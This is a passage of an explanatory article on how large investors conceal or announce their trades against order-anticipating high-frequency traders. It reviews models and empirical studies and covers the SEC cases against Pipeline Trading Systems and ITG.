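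| First order | Profit on it | Back-runners' response | Her second order | Profit on it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell 100,000 | −$136,900 | Sell 100,000 | Buy 235,700 | $204,700 | $67,800 |
| None | $0 | None | Buy 135,700 | $67,800 | $67,800 |
| Buy 100,000 | $63,100 | Buy 100,000 | Buy 35,700 | $4,700 | $67,800 |
| Buy 200,000 | $52,600 | Buy 200,000 | Sell 64,300 | $15,300 | $67,800 |

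If she starts by selling, the back-runners sell too, and she then buys at a low price. If she starts by buying 200,000 shares, the back-runners push the price above the true value, and she sells some of her shares. She is indifferent between these first trades only because the back-runners expect the right amount of noise. If they expected less, they would follow her more eagerly, and she would do better by misleading them.

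### How clear a view rivals need

When signals are poor enough, the investor goes back to an exact rule, because the errors in the signals already protect her. Adding more noise would only cost her money, as it would have cost Kyle's insider. She still trades less early on if rivals can see a little of that trading.

In the worked example, with one back-runner, she stops randomizing once the typical error in the signal exceeds about 18,000 shares. That accuracy is hard to achieve, and a lone rival might well fall short of it. With ten back-runners, the threshold is about 120,000 shares, which is larger than both the typical imbalance in noise trading and the typical size of her own order. Ten rivals can therefore force her to randomize even if their estimates are very rough, because each exploits a little of the information that leaks out.

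Yang and Zhu chose ten because a study of the Swedish stock market had data on ten high-frequency traders. They conclude that randomizing is likely in real markets. The threshold hardly changes when they divide the private information among 4, 100 or 10,000 investors.

Better signals can also hurt the back-runners, because the investor adds more noise as their signals improve. In the example, ten back-runners make a combined $9,300 when their errors are typically 100,000 shares, $7,100 when the errors are typically 50,000, and $5,600 when their signals are perfect. The standard deviation of the investor's random amount is about 30,000 shares when the errors are 100,000, and about twice that when the signals are perfect. With equal noise trading in the two periods, the last bit of accuracy lowers the back-runners' profits whenever there are at least four of them.

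The investor can even gain slightly when back-runners' signals are more accurate, but only if there are at least six back-runners. With ten, she makes $68,100 if their signals are perfect and $67,700 if they are off by 50,000 shares. If they are off by 100,000 shares, her profit rises back above $68,000.

A back-runner can infer an investor's orders without observing them directly, by subtracting the noise traders' orders from the total. Yang and Zhu note that the firms that fill orders for American retail brokers are in roughly this position, since small private investors are a fair stand-in for noise traders. They estimate that this knowledge could be worth between $2.5 billion and $15 billion a year to back-runners. The estimate comes from a model they call "extremely stylized", so it supports little more than the claim that the sums are large.

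### Where the argument is weaker

Yang and Zhu caution that their model has only two periods and takes noise trading as given. They write that a full dynamic model would be more realistic, but they found no way to solve one. Their model also leaves out the market making that many high-frequency traders do, and they expect that the results on who gains and loses would still be mixed if it were added.

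The investor in all of these models trades because she knows something about the share. A fund that needs a million shares to match an index has no such knowledge, and if it starts by selling, it only has more to buy later. So the argument applies fully to a hedge fund trading on what it knows, but less well to a pension fund that has a set list of shares to buy.

Hiding an order better doesn't always make it more profitable, either. *High-frequency Anticipatory Trading and Its Influences* (Xu and Cheng, 2023) models a fast trader who detects a large order before it executes and buys ahead of it. If this trader dislikes holding shares for long, it sells them again just as the large order arrives. This increases the number of shares on offer to the large investor, and under some conditions she ends up better off. An earlier version, *Are Front-running HFTs Harmful?* (Xu and Cheng, 2022), found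 that a vague enough signal about the order guarantees that the large investor isn't harmed, but that making the signal even vaguer tends to reduce her profit. Some investors announce their trades in advance for a related reason.

These results limit the case for hiding but don't overturn it. The fast trader helps the investor only if it soon sells what it bought. In Xu and Cheng's model, a fast trader that keeps its shares and continues to buy alongside her always harms her.

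### Random sizes, random times and hidden orders

Yang and Zhu suggest that a real program could randomize the size of its child orders, the intervals between them or the speed at which it trades. They cite evidence from Sağlam that regular orders cost more to execute. All of these methods have a cost, and the cheapest ones conceal the least about the program's trading.

The fund that buys 1,282 shares every 30 seconds could vary the moment of each purchase within its 30-second slot at almost no cost. With daily volatility of 2%, a $50 share typically moves by less than 4 cents in 30 seconds, up about as often as down, so the differences largely cancel out over 780 purchases. Varying the timing would defeat software that looks for exact intervals, but not a rival who adds up the morning's buying. In Yang and Zhu's terms, the fund would still be following an exact rule, because its total for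 the period has no noise.

Buying in random sizes costs more than buying the same number of shares each time. Suppose the program buys either 641 or 1,923 shares each time, with equal chances. The average is still 1,282, but the larger purchases push the price further. If the price moves in proportion to purchase size, the average cost of moving it rises by 25%. If the price moves in proportion to the square root of purchase size, the cost rises by about 10%.

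To hide its pace, the program has to run well ahead of or behind schedule, at random, for an hour or more. This exposes the fund to the market's ordinary swings. A $50 share with the same volatility typically moves about 39 cents in an hour, so a fund that is 100,000 shares behind schedule for an hour would typically gain or lose about $39,000. The gains and losses average out to zero, but that may not reassure a manager who has to explain the result to clients.

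An iceberg order hides size in another way. The fund places an order to buy 50,000 shares on a public exchange, which displays only 1,000 of them. Once those are filled, the exchange displays another 1,000. Other traders don't see the fund's full demand and react to it, but on most exchanges each new slice joins the back of the queue at that price, so the fund may miss sellers whom a fully visible order would have reached. A rival can also notice that the displayed shares keep refilling at the same price.

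Dark pools go further and display little or nothing. They often match trades halfway between the best public buying and selling prices, which saves the fund half the gap. But the fund has no assurance of trading, and may wait all afternoon for a seller while the public price moves away. A pool can keep out 100-share probes by setting a high minimum size, but that also keeps out most of the people who might have sold to the fund.

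### Pipeline's hidden trader

Pipeline Trading Systems opened a dark pool in 2004 on this principle. The SEC's *In the Matter of Pipeline Trading Systems LLC* (2011) describes how it worked. Customers had to place orders of at least 10,000, 25,000 or 100,000 shares, depending on the stock. When a customer placed an order, the stock's symbol turned orange on every other customer's screen, but the screen didn't show the price, the size or whether the customer was buying or selling. Pipeline advertised the system as "predator-proof" and as a place where large investors could find each other.

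In the first four months, a firm that Pipeline secretly owned took part in 97.5% of the trading, and through the end of 2009 it took part in about 80% of the volume. Pipeline had created this affiliate because it needed enough trading to attract customers, and it changed the affiliate's name to obscure the connection.

The affiliate tried to guess customers' orders and trade ahead of them, which the customers had come to Pipeline to avoid. It used market conditions, past trades and test orders placed in Pipeline and other dark pools to guess whether a customer was buying or selling. If it guessed that the customer was buying, it bought the same stock elsewhere and then sold it to the customer through Pipeline.

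Pipeline helped the affiliate guess. Most customers had to watch their screens for orange symbols, but the affiliate received the changes as data and built a record of exactly when each symbol was orange. Pipeline also lowered the minimum size for many stocks, partly to reduce the affiliate's risk.

Pipeline even gave its affiliate the details of its randomization. After a trade or a cancellation, a symbol stayed orange for a random time before going out, so that onlookers couldn't tell exactly when an order had gone. Customers knew about the random delay but not its limits, while the affiliate knew that it lasted from about one minute to about two. If a symbol was still orange well over two minutes after a trade, the affiliate could conclude that somebody still had an order there, but customers could only suspect it.

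The harm to customers is hard to measure. The SEC found that prices generally moved further against customers who traded with the affiliate than against those who traded with other customers, but said that other factors may have caused much of the difference. The affiliate lost about $19.7 million from 2004 to 2006 and made $32.2 million from 2008 to 2010, but over its whole life its expenses exceeded its trading gains. Pipeline paid the affiliate's traders partly for giving customers good prices, but it compared those prices only with the market in the ten minutes before and after each trade, so a customer's price still counted as good if the affiliate had pushed the price up earlier.

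Pipeline settled without admitting or denying the findings. Investment Executive reported that the company agreed to pay $1 million, and that its founder and its chairman agreed to pay $100,000 each.

### ITG's Project Omega

Pipeline's affiliate mostly had to guess at customers' orders, but a secret trading desk at the broker ITG could see them. According to an SEC press release (2015), ITG ran the desk, called Project Omega, for more than a year while telling the public that it traded only on behalf of customers. For eight months, the desk had live feeds of ITG customers' orders and trades.

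One of its strategies closely resembled the affiliate's. From April to December 2010, Project Omega detected open orders from brokers who used ITG, took a position in the same direction on the public markets, and then traded against those orders in ITG's dark pool, POSIT. It also took steps to ensure that ITG had set these customers up to trade "aggressively", so that they paid the full gap between the buying and selling prices. Project Omega traded about 1.3 billion shares in all, including about 262 million with unsuspecting customers in POSIT.

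ITG admitted wrongdoing and paid $20.3 million, although Project Omega had brought in only about $2.1 million. In November 2018 the SEC charged the firm again, this time for disclosing dark pool clients' confidential trading information. ITG paid another $12 million without admitting or denying the findings.

Better randomization would not have protected ITG's customers. The feed showed the desk the orders that customers had sent to ITG's algorithms, so the desk did not have to reconstruct those orders from their pieces. The hundreds of institutions in Beason and Wahal's data also relied on a broker's algorithms to split their orders. Such an institution can hide its intentions from the market only if its broker also keeps them secret.

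## The case for announcing trades in advance

At Pipeline and ITG, a few insiders secretly profited from customers' orders. A fund can instead announce its trades to everybody in advance if they don't reflect an opinion about the companies involved. An index fund, for example, has to buy a company's shares when the company joins a published list such as the S&P 500.

### Sunshine trading

Sunshine trading means announcing an order before placing it. Admati and Pfleiderer (1991), in *Sunshine Trading and Financial Market Equilibrium*, modeled traders with no private information who announce the size of their orders. The announcement shows the market which orders carry no news about the share's value, and it brings together people who want to trade in opposite directions.

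Kyle's model of insider trading illustrates the first effect. In the earlier example, 100,000 shares of net buying raised the price by 50 cents, so a fund that buys that many without announcing it overpays by $50,000. If the fund announces the order and the market makers believe it has no private information, they can subtract its shares from net buying before they set the price, and on average the fund doesn't overpay.

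The second effect occurs even when no insider is trading. A pension fund that planned to sell the same shares next week may move its sale to the announced day, and dealers can set money aside for the trade.

Admati and Pfleiderer conclude that announcing trades usually lowers costs for those who do it but may help or harm everyone else. In Kyle's model, it harms other uninformed traders. Suppose the fund's orders had supplied half the variance of the noise trading. Once the fund announces them, market makers can subtract them, which leaves less noise to hide the insider's trades, and 100,000 shares of net buying raise the price by 71 cents instead of 50. Cespa and Vives (2025), in *Market opacity and fragility*, are more optimistic about openness. In their model, opacity discourages people who are not regular dealers from stepping in, which can turn a small shortage of counterparties into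 a rout, and more transparency about orders raises total welfare.

Announcing trades in advance helps a fund only if the market believes that the fund has no private information about the shares. An insider who knows that a share is about to rise would also claim to know nothing. An index fund can support its claim by pointing to the published list of shares in its index, but a hedge fund that picks shares by research has no such proof, so it still has reason to add random amounts to its orders.

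Nasdaq ran something close to an experiment in announcing trades when it temporarily let traders "flash" an order to its members for a moment before the order went to another exchange. Skjeltorp, Sojli and Tham (2016), in *Flashes of Trading Intent at NASDAQ*, found that market quality improved when Nasdaq introduced flash orders and worsened when it withdrew them. In an earlier version, *Sunshine Trading* (2012), they suggested that less informed traders used the flashes to advertise for counterparties. But a flash lasts less than a second, so the result may not hold for an order announced days ahead.

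### When rivals sell first

Admati and Pfleiderer's model has only one round of trading, so nobody can trade ahead of the announced order. *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) models a trader who has to sell, perhaps because lenders want their money back, and whose rivals know this and can trade ahead of the sale.

In their main example, two traders each hold eight shares, the price is $116, and each share sold lowers it by $1. One trader has to sell everything. If he could do it secretly, the price would fall to $108 and he would receive an average of $112 a share, or $896 in all. But the other trader, the predator, knows and sells his own eight shares at the same time. The price falls to $100, and the forced seller receives only $864. The predator then buys ten shares as the price recovers to $110. He sold eight shares at an average of $108 and bought the first eight back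 at an average of $104, so he gained $32, the same amount the forced seller lost.

Competition among predators reduces the damage, because each wants to buy back before the others do. Brunnermeier and Pedersen varied the number of traders in their model while keeping the traders' total holdings the same. The price falls $3.33 below its final level with two predators and one forced seller, but only 26 cents below it with 18 predators and nine forced sellers. Even with an unlimited number of predators, though, the forced sellers receive less than they would in a secret sale, because the price drops early and they sell most of their shares after the drop.

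Sunshine trading can succeed in the model if rivals have enough unused capacity to buy when the news comes out. They then compete for the shares immediately, and the seller does better than by selling in secret. Brunnermeier and Pedersen doubt that rivals will keep that much in reserve. Idle money earns nothing, so traders hold it back only if they expect to profit occasionally from another trader's crisis. Under their formula, with 11 traders and a 10% chance that one of them gets into trouble, each trader fills 99% of its capacity beforehand.

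The best-known real case Brunnermeier and Pedersen discuss is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998. *Business Week* wrote that Goldman Sachs and other firms that had dealt with the fund sold the same assets because they knew it would have to sell. Goldman admitted selling but said it had acted honorably and had no confidential information. Brunnermeier and Pedersen advise that any information a trader discloses should reach as many people as possible. A leak to two or three rivals may be worse than either secrecy or a public announcement.

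### How long a price movement lasts

In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, a sale holds the price down until somebody buys the shares back. In real markets, part of the fall usually fades as new buyers arrive. Bessembinder, Carrion and colleagues added this recovery to the theory in *Liquidity, Resiliency and Market Quality Around Predictable Trades* (2015). They call a market resilient if a trade's temporary effect on the price fades quickly.

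Their model has three periods: before, during and after a fund's announced sale. If the sale carries no information, the price in each period is

price = value − γ × (net sales now + θ × net sales one period ago + θ² × net sales two periods ago)

Here γ is the temporary effect of selling one unit, and θ is the fraction of that effect still left one period later. A low θ means a resilient market. Other traders know about the sale and can trade in all three periods, but they have to end with the same holdings they started with.

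If a fund sells 20 units of an asset worth $100, γ is 5 cents and nobody else reacts, the fund receives $99 per unit. If θ is one-half and a single rival knows about the sale, the rival makes the most money by selling 6.4 units beforehand, buying 7.1 from the fund during the sale and selling the remaining 0.7 afterwards. The fund then receives $99.19 per unit, more than it would without the rival, because half the effect of the rival's early selling has worn off by the time the fund sells, and the rival's purchases support the price during the sale.

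Many competing rivals do even more for the fund. They sell ten units beforehand, buy 15 during the sale and sell five afterwards, which makes the price $99.50 in every period and leaves them no profit. The table, calculated from the model's equations, gives the price that the fund receives:

| Effect left after one period (θ) | Nobody else reacts | One rival | Many competing rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
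| 0% | $99.00 | $99.33 | $99.67 |
| 50% | $99.00 | $99.19 | $99.50 |
| 90% | $99.00 | $98.85 | $99.17 |
| 100% | $99.00 | $98.67 | $99.00 |

A lone rival starts to harm the fund when θ rises above roughly three-quarters. Competing rivals never harm it, but they don't help much when price effects last. If the sale carries information, part of its effect on the price is permanent, and a lone rival can harm the fund even in fairly resilient markets.

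The length of a period also matters. If 98% of an effect survives each second, nearly all of it is left after two or three seconds, but only 30% after a minute. A rival who can predict the exact second of the sale can therefore do harm in a market where one who knows only the day cannot. Schoeneborn and Schied (2007), in *Liquidation in the Face of Adversity*, also concluded that a seller should sometimes announce a sale and sometimes hide it, depending on the market's liquidity, the number of competitors and how long those competitors can wait.

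### An oil fund that publishes its trading days

Bessembinder and colleagues tested the theory on the United States Oil Fund, which offers investors the return on crude oil by holding futures instead of storing oil. Futures are contracts for oil delivered in a particular month. Before each contract expires, the fund has to sell it and buy the next month's, which is called a roll. The fund publishes the dates of its rolls, and anyone can work out their size from its assets. One trader told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2009 that profiting from the rolls was "like taking candy from a baby".

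The study covers the 12 rolls between March 2008 and February 2009. Over that year the fund grew from $0.47 billion to $3.92 billion, and its sales grew from 1% to 16% of the day's trading in the expiring contract. If predators had been active, trading should have become harder on those days. By most measures it became slightly easier. The table gives spreads, the gaps between the best buying and selling prices, in basis points, or hundredths of a percent:

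| | Other days | Roll days |
|---|---|---|
| Spread, expiring contract | 1.17 | 1.13 |
| Spread, next contract | 1.51 | 1.40 |
| Expiring contracts that buyers bid for near the best price | 48 | 53 |
| Next-month contracts on offer near the best price | 19 | 21 |
| Accounts supplying liquidity, expiring contract | 9,698 | 10,470 |
| Accounts supplying liquidity, next contract | 860 | 1,416 |

The market for the expiring contract was very resilient. On roll days, only about 1% of a trade's temporary effect on the price remained after a minute. In the next month's contract, 69% remained after one minute and 33% after three.

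Bessembinder and colleagues also had regulators' records of who made each trade. They set aside accounts that ended the week with a much larger or smaller position, and sorted the rest by how they traded before, during and after the roll. The strategy of selling the expiring contract before the fund did, then buying it on the roll day and afterwards, became significantly more common. The resiliency model predicts this combination of early selling and later support. They found no increase in selling alongside the fund on the roll day, which predatory trading would have caused.

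The fund still paid about 25 basis points a roll, or 3% a year. At that rate, rolling the $3.92 billion it held in February 2009 cost nearly $10 million. Prices had typically moved 18 basis points against the fund before it started to trade, which suggests that some traders were trading ahead of it. The whole movement had disappeared by the time the contract expired, as one would expect if the fund's trades contained no information about oil.

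Bessembinder and colleagues consider the cost moderate for a fund that replaces its entire portfolio 12 times a year. But no fund of the same size rolled the same contracts in secret, so the study can't show whether secrecy would have been cheaper.

### Index funds that hide

Index funds allow a closer comparison. Standard & Poor's changed its index without warning until 1989, when it began giving a week's notice. Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite evidence that the price of a newly added share now jumps at the announcement, keeps rising until the share joins the index and then partly falls back.

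Li, in *Should Passive Investors Actively Manage Their Trades?*, examined 732 American exchange-traded funds (ETFs), most of which have daily holdings from 2012 to 2020 that show what they bought and sold. About 56% of the funds follow public indexes that announce changes at least five days ahead, and these funds trade at the closing price on the day of the change. Over those five days, prices moved against them by an average of 67 basis points, about three times what large investors pay on similar unannounced orders. About 20 basis points of that move reversed within 20 days.

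Another 7% of the funds hide the timing of their trades by reporting their holdings only once a month. Li matched 16 of these with 16 open funds that track the same indexes. The returns of each pair were almost identical except around index changes, when the secretive funds did better, saving about 34 basis points per trade. The remaining 37% of funds hide what they will trade by following their own indexes and not announcing changes to them. Li estimates that they save 30 basis points per trade.

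Both savings are about half of the 67 basis points, but the second, 30 basis points, is not directly comparable with that figure. It is the difference in how far prices reversed over the 60 days after the trade, while the 67 is for the days before the trade, when the difference was only 14 basis points. For a typical fund, which replaces 16% of its portfolio a year, saving 30 basis points per trade is worth 9.6 basis points a year, and saving 14 is worth 4.5.

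It is also unclear how much of the saving comes from secrecy. The open funds' trades made up only about a tenth of the extra volume on the day of an index change, so other investors who followed or bet on the same index probably caused much of the price movement. A fund that trades a few days early or late avoids this crowd, and might avoid it even if it published its timetable. The funds with private indexes trade in a single day at the close, so they can't be saving money by spreading out their trades, but they may benefit because few others are buying the same shares that day.

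### The industry's reply

Fund companies objected to Li's description of them. In *ETF industry hits back at claim index rebalances kill returns*, Gordon quoted Brett Pybus of BlackRock as saying that its funds may trade before, on or after the day of an index change. Timo Pfeiffer of Solactive, which compiles indexes, agreed that fund managers have this freedom, though his firm had estimated a similar cost, nine basis points a year for large American companies. Li's holdings data suggest that most managers seldom use this freedom, since 93% of the funds completed each change within a day.

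BlackRock also argued that openness makes a fund's own shares cheaper to trade. If everyone can see what the fund holds, dealers can price its shares more accurately and offer narrower spreads. Pybus, citing an internal analysis, said that these spreads "largely compensated for" the losses from index changes. Even if he is right, the gain goes mainly to people who trade the fund's shares often. Someone who holds the shares for 30 years pays the spread only when buying and selling, but bears the cost of every index change in between.

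The rush to trade at the close has continued. Swedroe's *The Hidden Costs of Index Replication* describes a study of index changes from 2019 to 2023. In the roughly ten seconds between 4 p.m. and the final closing price, shares joining an index rose nine basis points relative to shares not involved in the change. By the next morning they had fallen 13 basis points.

*On the hidden costs of passive investing* (Tasitsiomi, 2025) models the rush as a game between an index fund's manager and a trader. The manager has ten trading days to buy five million shares priced at $50. Buying early is cheaper but creates tracking error, a gap between the fund's return and the index's. The trader builds up 500,000 shares after the announcement and sells them to the manager at the end.

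If the manager cares only about cost, she buys gradually and saves about $21 million compared with buying everything on the last day, with a tracking error of only about three basis points. The trader makes about $2 million. If she cares a lot about tracking error, she pays slightly more than she would by buying steadily on the last day, and the trader makes about $14 million. He makes this money by buying many more shares than he needs, to push the price up, and starting to sell a day or two before the index changes.

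Tasitsiomi was interested in orders of magnitude, and the sums are probably too high for an ordinary index change. In the benchmark case, the price rises by about $5, or 10%, which is 15 times Li's average. The direction of the result is more believable. Even with no trader in the model, buying gradually saves millions. The manager loses most by insisting on buying at a single moment that everyone knows, and she could stop doing that without hiding what she intends to buy.

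### When openness pays

A trader gains from announcing a trade if others believe it has no private information, if many of them compete to take the other side, and if the market recovers quickly from each trade. The oil fund came close to meeting all three conditions. Long-Term Capital Management had an obvious reason to sell, but too few rivals had money to buy. Index funds have an obvious motive and plenty of counterparties, but the price movements they face last longer. Of the 67 basis points in Li's data, 47 remained after 20 days. Joining an index may make a share more valuable, which would explain some of this persistence. But when early purchases keep the price high for days, competition among traders can do little to lower the fund's costs.

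According to press reports, the oil fund normally used contracts that guaranteed it the day's settlement price, the average over the last two minutes of regular trading. The firms on the other side of these contracts traded in the market whenever they chose, so although everyone knew the date, direction and approximate size of the roll, nobody could predict the minute when most of the trades would arrive.

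## What detection costs large investors

The oil fund published its dates, so its rivals had nothing to detect. Most large investors don't announce their trades, and how much they should spend on hiding them depends on how much they lose when rivals detect them. That loss is hard to measure because rivals may trade alongside a fund for reasons unrelated to detecting it.

Suppose a fund starts buying a stock at 10:00, an HFT buys the same stock at 10:05, and the fund pays a higher price for the rest of its order. The HFT may have inferred that a large buyer was active. It may instead have reacted to the same news that prompted the fund to buy, in which case the price would have risen anyway. Or it may be a market maker that sold borrowed shares to the fund at 10:01 and is buying them back to avoid holding a position for long.

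Hiding its trades helps the fund mainly against rivals who infer its plans from them. Random timing doesn't stop a rival from reading the news, and a market maker that is short of shares has to buy them back whether or not it knows who bought them.

### The seconds before other people's trades

Hirschey (2012), in *Predictability in Order Flow*, looked for anticipation in Nasdaq's 2009 records, which labeled each trader as a high-frequency trader (HFT) or not. HFTs accounted for about 40% of the dollar volume, and a little over half of their volume came from aggressive orders. Hirschey studied only these orders, to exclude trades in which HFTs were supplying shares to others.

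Every second, he ranked stocks by HFTs' net buying. Over the next 30 seconds, other traders also tended to buy the stocks at the top of the ranking. In the median stock, their aggressive purchases exceeded their aggressive sales by about 28 shares, and prices kept rising. The stocks that HFTs sold most heavily showed the reverse.

The pattern remained when Hirschey left out periods with news about the stock. It also remained after he controlled for other traders' own earlier trades and for recent price changes, so it doesn't come only from investors who keep buying or who chase rising prices. Some HFTs' trades predicted other people's orders better than average month after month. The published version, *Do High-Frequency Traders Anticipate Buying and Selling Pressure?*, adds that the effect is stronger when other traders find it harder to disguise their orders. These results are fairly good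 evidence against the news explanation, but no database covers all company news, and an HFT that responds first to a change in the price of a related share would produce much the same pattern.

Investors often send orders for the same share to several exchanges at once. Michael Lewis's book *Flash Boys* popularized the claim that HFTs see the first order trade and race to the other exchanges before the rest arrive. Aquilina and Ysusi (2016), economists at the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, tested this claim in *Are high-frequency traders anticipating the order flow?* They examined 120 shares on three exchanges in 2013, using records that identified the member firm behind every order.

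Aquilina and Ysusi counted how often HFTs withdrew their offers or traded in the investor's direction between two such orders. This happened in fewer than 2% of cases when the orders arrived in the same millisecond, and in fewer than 6.5% when they arrived one to three milliseconds apart. HFTs did so about as often between orders that merely went in the same direction, so the researchers found no sign of a systematic race. They suggest this is because London's exchanges are only a few miles apart and because British brokers, unlike American ones, don't have to send each order to the exchange with the best price, which makes their choices harder to predict.

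Over several seconds, Aquilina and Ysusi did find a pattern consistent with HFTs buying ahead of large purchases and then selling to the investor. The HFT on the other side of an investor's trade had started about 4% of the ten preceding trades when the investor's trade was small or medium-sized, and about 8% for the largest trades. Hirschey's test gave a similar result in London, though the effect seemed weaker than on Nasdaq. But Aquilina and Ysusi did not separate out the effect of news, and they concluded that HFTs might simply have reacted to it faster.

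Bae (2015), in *Essays on Market Microstructure*, followed individual accounts in Korean index futures over 66 trading days in 2009. Bae studied how short-term traders, who held a position for less than three minutes on average, behaved before 36,164 trades that were among the largest 1%. The large traders typically began with small orders in the same direction as the large trade. Meanwhile, the short-term traders built up positions and correctly anticipated the large trade's direction 56.06% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After the large trade moved the price, they closed their positions by trading with smaller traders.

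Speed doesn't seem to be the main reason for short-term traders' success. Bae tested intervals from five seconds to four minutes and found that the link between these traders' positions and the coming large trade was stronger over longer intervals. They also did better when the large trader's early orders were bigger. This suggests that they inferred the coming trade from those orders rather than acting on the same news, although a large trader with urgent news might also start with bigger orders.

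In Bae's model, a large trader buys over two periods. Without a rival, an even split would be cheapest. With one, a larger first purchase is more likely to reveal the second, so the trader has a reason to buy less at first. If the chance of detection equals the fraction of the order bought in the first period, the trader does best to buy about 42% first and 58% second.

### Swedish orders that lasted more than a day

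The Nasdaq, London and Korean studies show who traded before whom, but not what the investors paid. To measure this, van Kervel and Menkveld (2019), in *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders*, used the trading records of four large institutions to reconstruct 5,136 orders in Swedish index shares between January 2011 and March 2013. The average order was worth $2.2 million, or 3.9% of a day's trading, and took just over four hours. They could also follow ten large HFTs by name, because the exchange published the firms behind each trade at the end of the day.

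At first the HFTs traded against the orders, as market makers would. While an institution was buying, they sold a net total of about $20,000 of the share during the first seven hours. If the order lasted longer, they switched to buying until they held about $300,000. Buying back the first $20,000 would have returned their position to zero, so inventory management can't explain most of this buying. Only about a sixth of the institutions' purchases lasted long enough for the HFTs to switch.

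Van Kervel and Menkveld then matched each order with a period when none of the four institutions was trading that share but volume, volatility and price changes were similar. In those periods HFTs again traded against the price movement at first, but in the periods matched with purchases they didn't later switch to trading with it. The switch therefore seems to depend on the order and not just on market conditions. The comparison can't rule out that the HFTs and the institution had learned the same thing about the company.

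It is much less clear how much the HFTs' buying cost the institutions. The study's figures changed a good deal between the drafts of January 2016 and September 2017, partly because the first draft treated each day's trading as a separate order and the second joined orders that continued overnight:

| | 2016 draft | 2017 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Number of orders | 5,910 | 5,136 |
| Average cost, in basis points | 7.4 | 8.27 |
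| When HFTs began to trade with purchases | After about an hour | After about seven hours |
| Extra cost when HFTs traded with the order | $3,024 | $4,480 |
| Extra HFT profit on the same orders | $1,244 | $850 |

The last two rows compare an average order with one where HFTs traded one standard deviation more than average in the institution's direction. In both drafts, such orders cost about twice as much as the average order, but HFTs collected 41% of the extra cost in the first draft and 19% in the second.

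Some of the remainder may have gone to other traders who followed the same orders, such as banks' own trading desks, which the data don't identify. Some of it probably wasn't caused by detection. The orders that HFTs joined were the better-informed ones, with a lasting effect on the price of about 15 basis points instead of 6. If an institution is right about a share, the price is likely to rise while it buys, with or without HFTs. Van Kervel and Menkveld don't claim that HFTs caused the higher costs, and the $4,480 may mostly reflect which orders HFTs choose to join.

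### When Canada charged for messages

A change that hinders HFTs but not the institutions is a better test of cause and effect. On April 1, 2012, the Canadian regulator IIROC began charging traders for every message they sent to an exchange, not only for their trades. Market-making HFTs sent about 33 orders for each trade, so the fee affected them most. Over the next three months, HFTs placed 21% fewer orders.

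Korajczyk and Murphy (2019), in *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades*, used IIROC's records to reconstruct about 1.2 million large trades between January 2012 and June 2013. They compared costs in the three months before the fee with costs in the three months after. One part of the cost was the same for every trade, and it rose by 3.0 basis points, probably because HFTs widened their spreads to pay the fee. The other part increased with the size of the trade, and it fell by 14.5%. Together, the change in cost in basis points was

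3.0 − 0.98 × ln(value of the trade ÷ $100,000)

The table applies this formula to trades of different sizes. The amounts are in Canadian dollars, which were then worth about as much as American ones.

| Value of the trade | Change in cost (basis points) | Change in cost ($) |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | +3.0 | +30 |
| $720,000 (the average) | +1.1 | +77 |
| $2.1 million | 0 | 0 |
| $6.8 million (the top 1% were larger) | −1.1 | −770 |
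| $10 million | −1.5 | −1,510 |

Trades larger than $2.1 million were only 7% of the institutions' trades but about 45% of their volume. Most trades therefore became more expensive when HFTs pulled back, while a large share of the volume became cheaper to trade. Malinova, Park and Riordan studied the same fee and found that spreads for small private investors rose by 0.9 basis points.

Other things may have changed in April 2012, so Korajczyk and Murphy also sorted the institutions by how well their past trades had turned out. The part of the trading cost that grows with order size fell by 27.5% for the most successful third and 10.1% for the middle third, but did not clearly fall for the least successful third. Calmer markets would have helped all three groups, whereas the difference between them fits back-running, which is profitable only if the order reflects real information.

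But fewer HFT orders could reduce costs by hampering either inference or inventory management. To separate the two, Korajczyk and Murphy followed the most active market-making HFT in each share. It typically shed 21.6% of a modest position within 15 minutes when no institution was trading heavily, and 32.4% when one was. They attribute the extra 10.8 points, a third of the total, to what the HFT had inferred from the order, and the rest to ordinary inventory management. HFTs also bought more during institutional purchases regardless of their holdings, which inventory management doesn't explain.

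The one-third is a rough estimate. The same calculation gives one-sixth for the most extreme positions, and a market maker may also find it easier to unload shares when an institution has made the market busier. If one-third is roughly right, most of the competition that a fund faces from market makers arises because they are replacing shares they have just sold, and better hiding would do little about that.

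Korajczyk and Murphy also found that past returns and imbalances in trades and waiting orders helped predict when an institution was active. Anyone can see these signals. According to *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025), it is "all but impossible" to identify real parent orders accurately in the public record. But a rival can still profit, as in Korea, if it is right slightly more often than wrong.

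### What regularity costs

Some algorithms leave patterns that a person can see. On July 19, 2012, the price of Coca-Cola shares fell for half an hour, rose for half an hour, and alternated this way for much of the day. Three other large American stocks did the same. In *Order anticipation around predictable trades*, Sağlam (2020) suspects that a scheduled algorithm caused the pattern. One of the afternoon lows came a few minutes early, as if others had begun to buy before the next rise.

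Sağlam's main evidence comes from more than 20,000 VWAP orders in S&P 500 stocks between January 2011 and March 2012. The orders came from 146 investors, but all went through one broker, so they differed less in method than most large orders do. Sağlam measured how much the sizes of the child orders and the intervals between them varied, and how closely the number of shares traded tracked elapsed time.

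The median order cost 2.7 basis points. An order one standard deviation more regular on any of the three measures cost 1.6 to 1.8 basis points more, after controlling for other influences on cost. That is about $170 on an average order of $1 million.

Regular orders might be expensive for some reason unrelated to detection, so Sağlam used two events that made orders harder to anticipate. The SEC banned unfiltered access, which had let some traders send orders to exchanges without passing through a broker's checks. Noise trading also increased, which gives large orders more cover. The extra cost of regular orders shrank in both cases. Of all these designs, Sağlam's probably isolates inference best, because faster reaction to news would not explain why even-sized child orders cost more, or why the difference should shrink when other people trade more at random.

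He found no support for sunshine trading in these orders, since predictable orders from uninformed investors were not cheaper to execute. Unlike the oil fund, these investors hadn't announced their trades, so other traders had to guess whether an order came from an informed investor.

*The Cost of Exposing Large Institutional Orders to Electronic Liquidity Providers* examined firms that trade directly with a broker, away from the exchanges. When a broker sent these firms pieces of a large order (child orders), apparently to avoid exchange fees, each piece traded at a slightly better price, but the whole order (the parent order) cost more. The paper used clients who had forbidden their broker to use these firms as a comparison. The evidence suggests that the firms quickly recognized the parent order because they knew which broker was sending the pieces. A fund that judges its broker by the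 price of each small trade could miss the higher overall cost.

### Newer evidence, and some that points the other way

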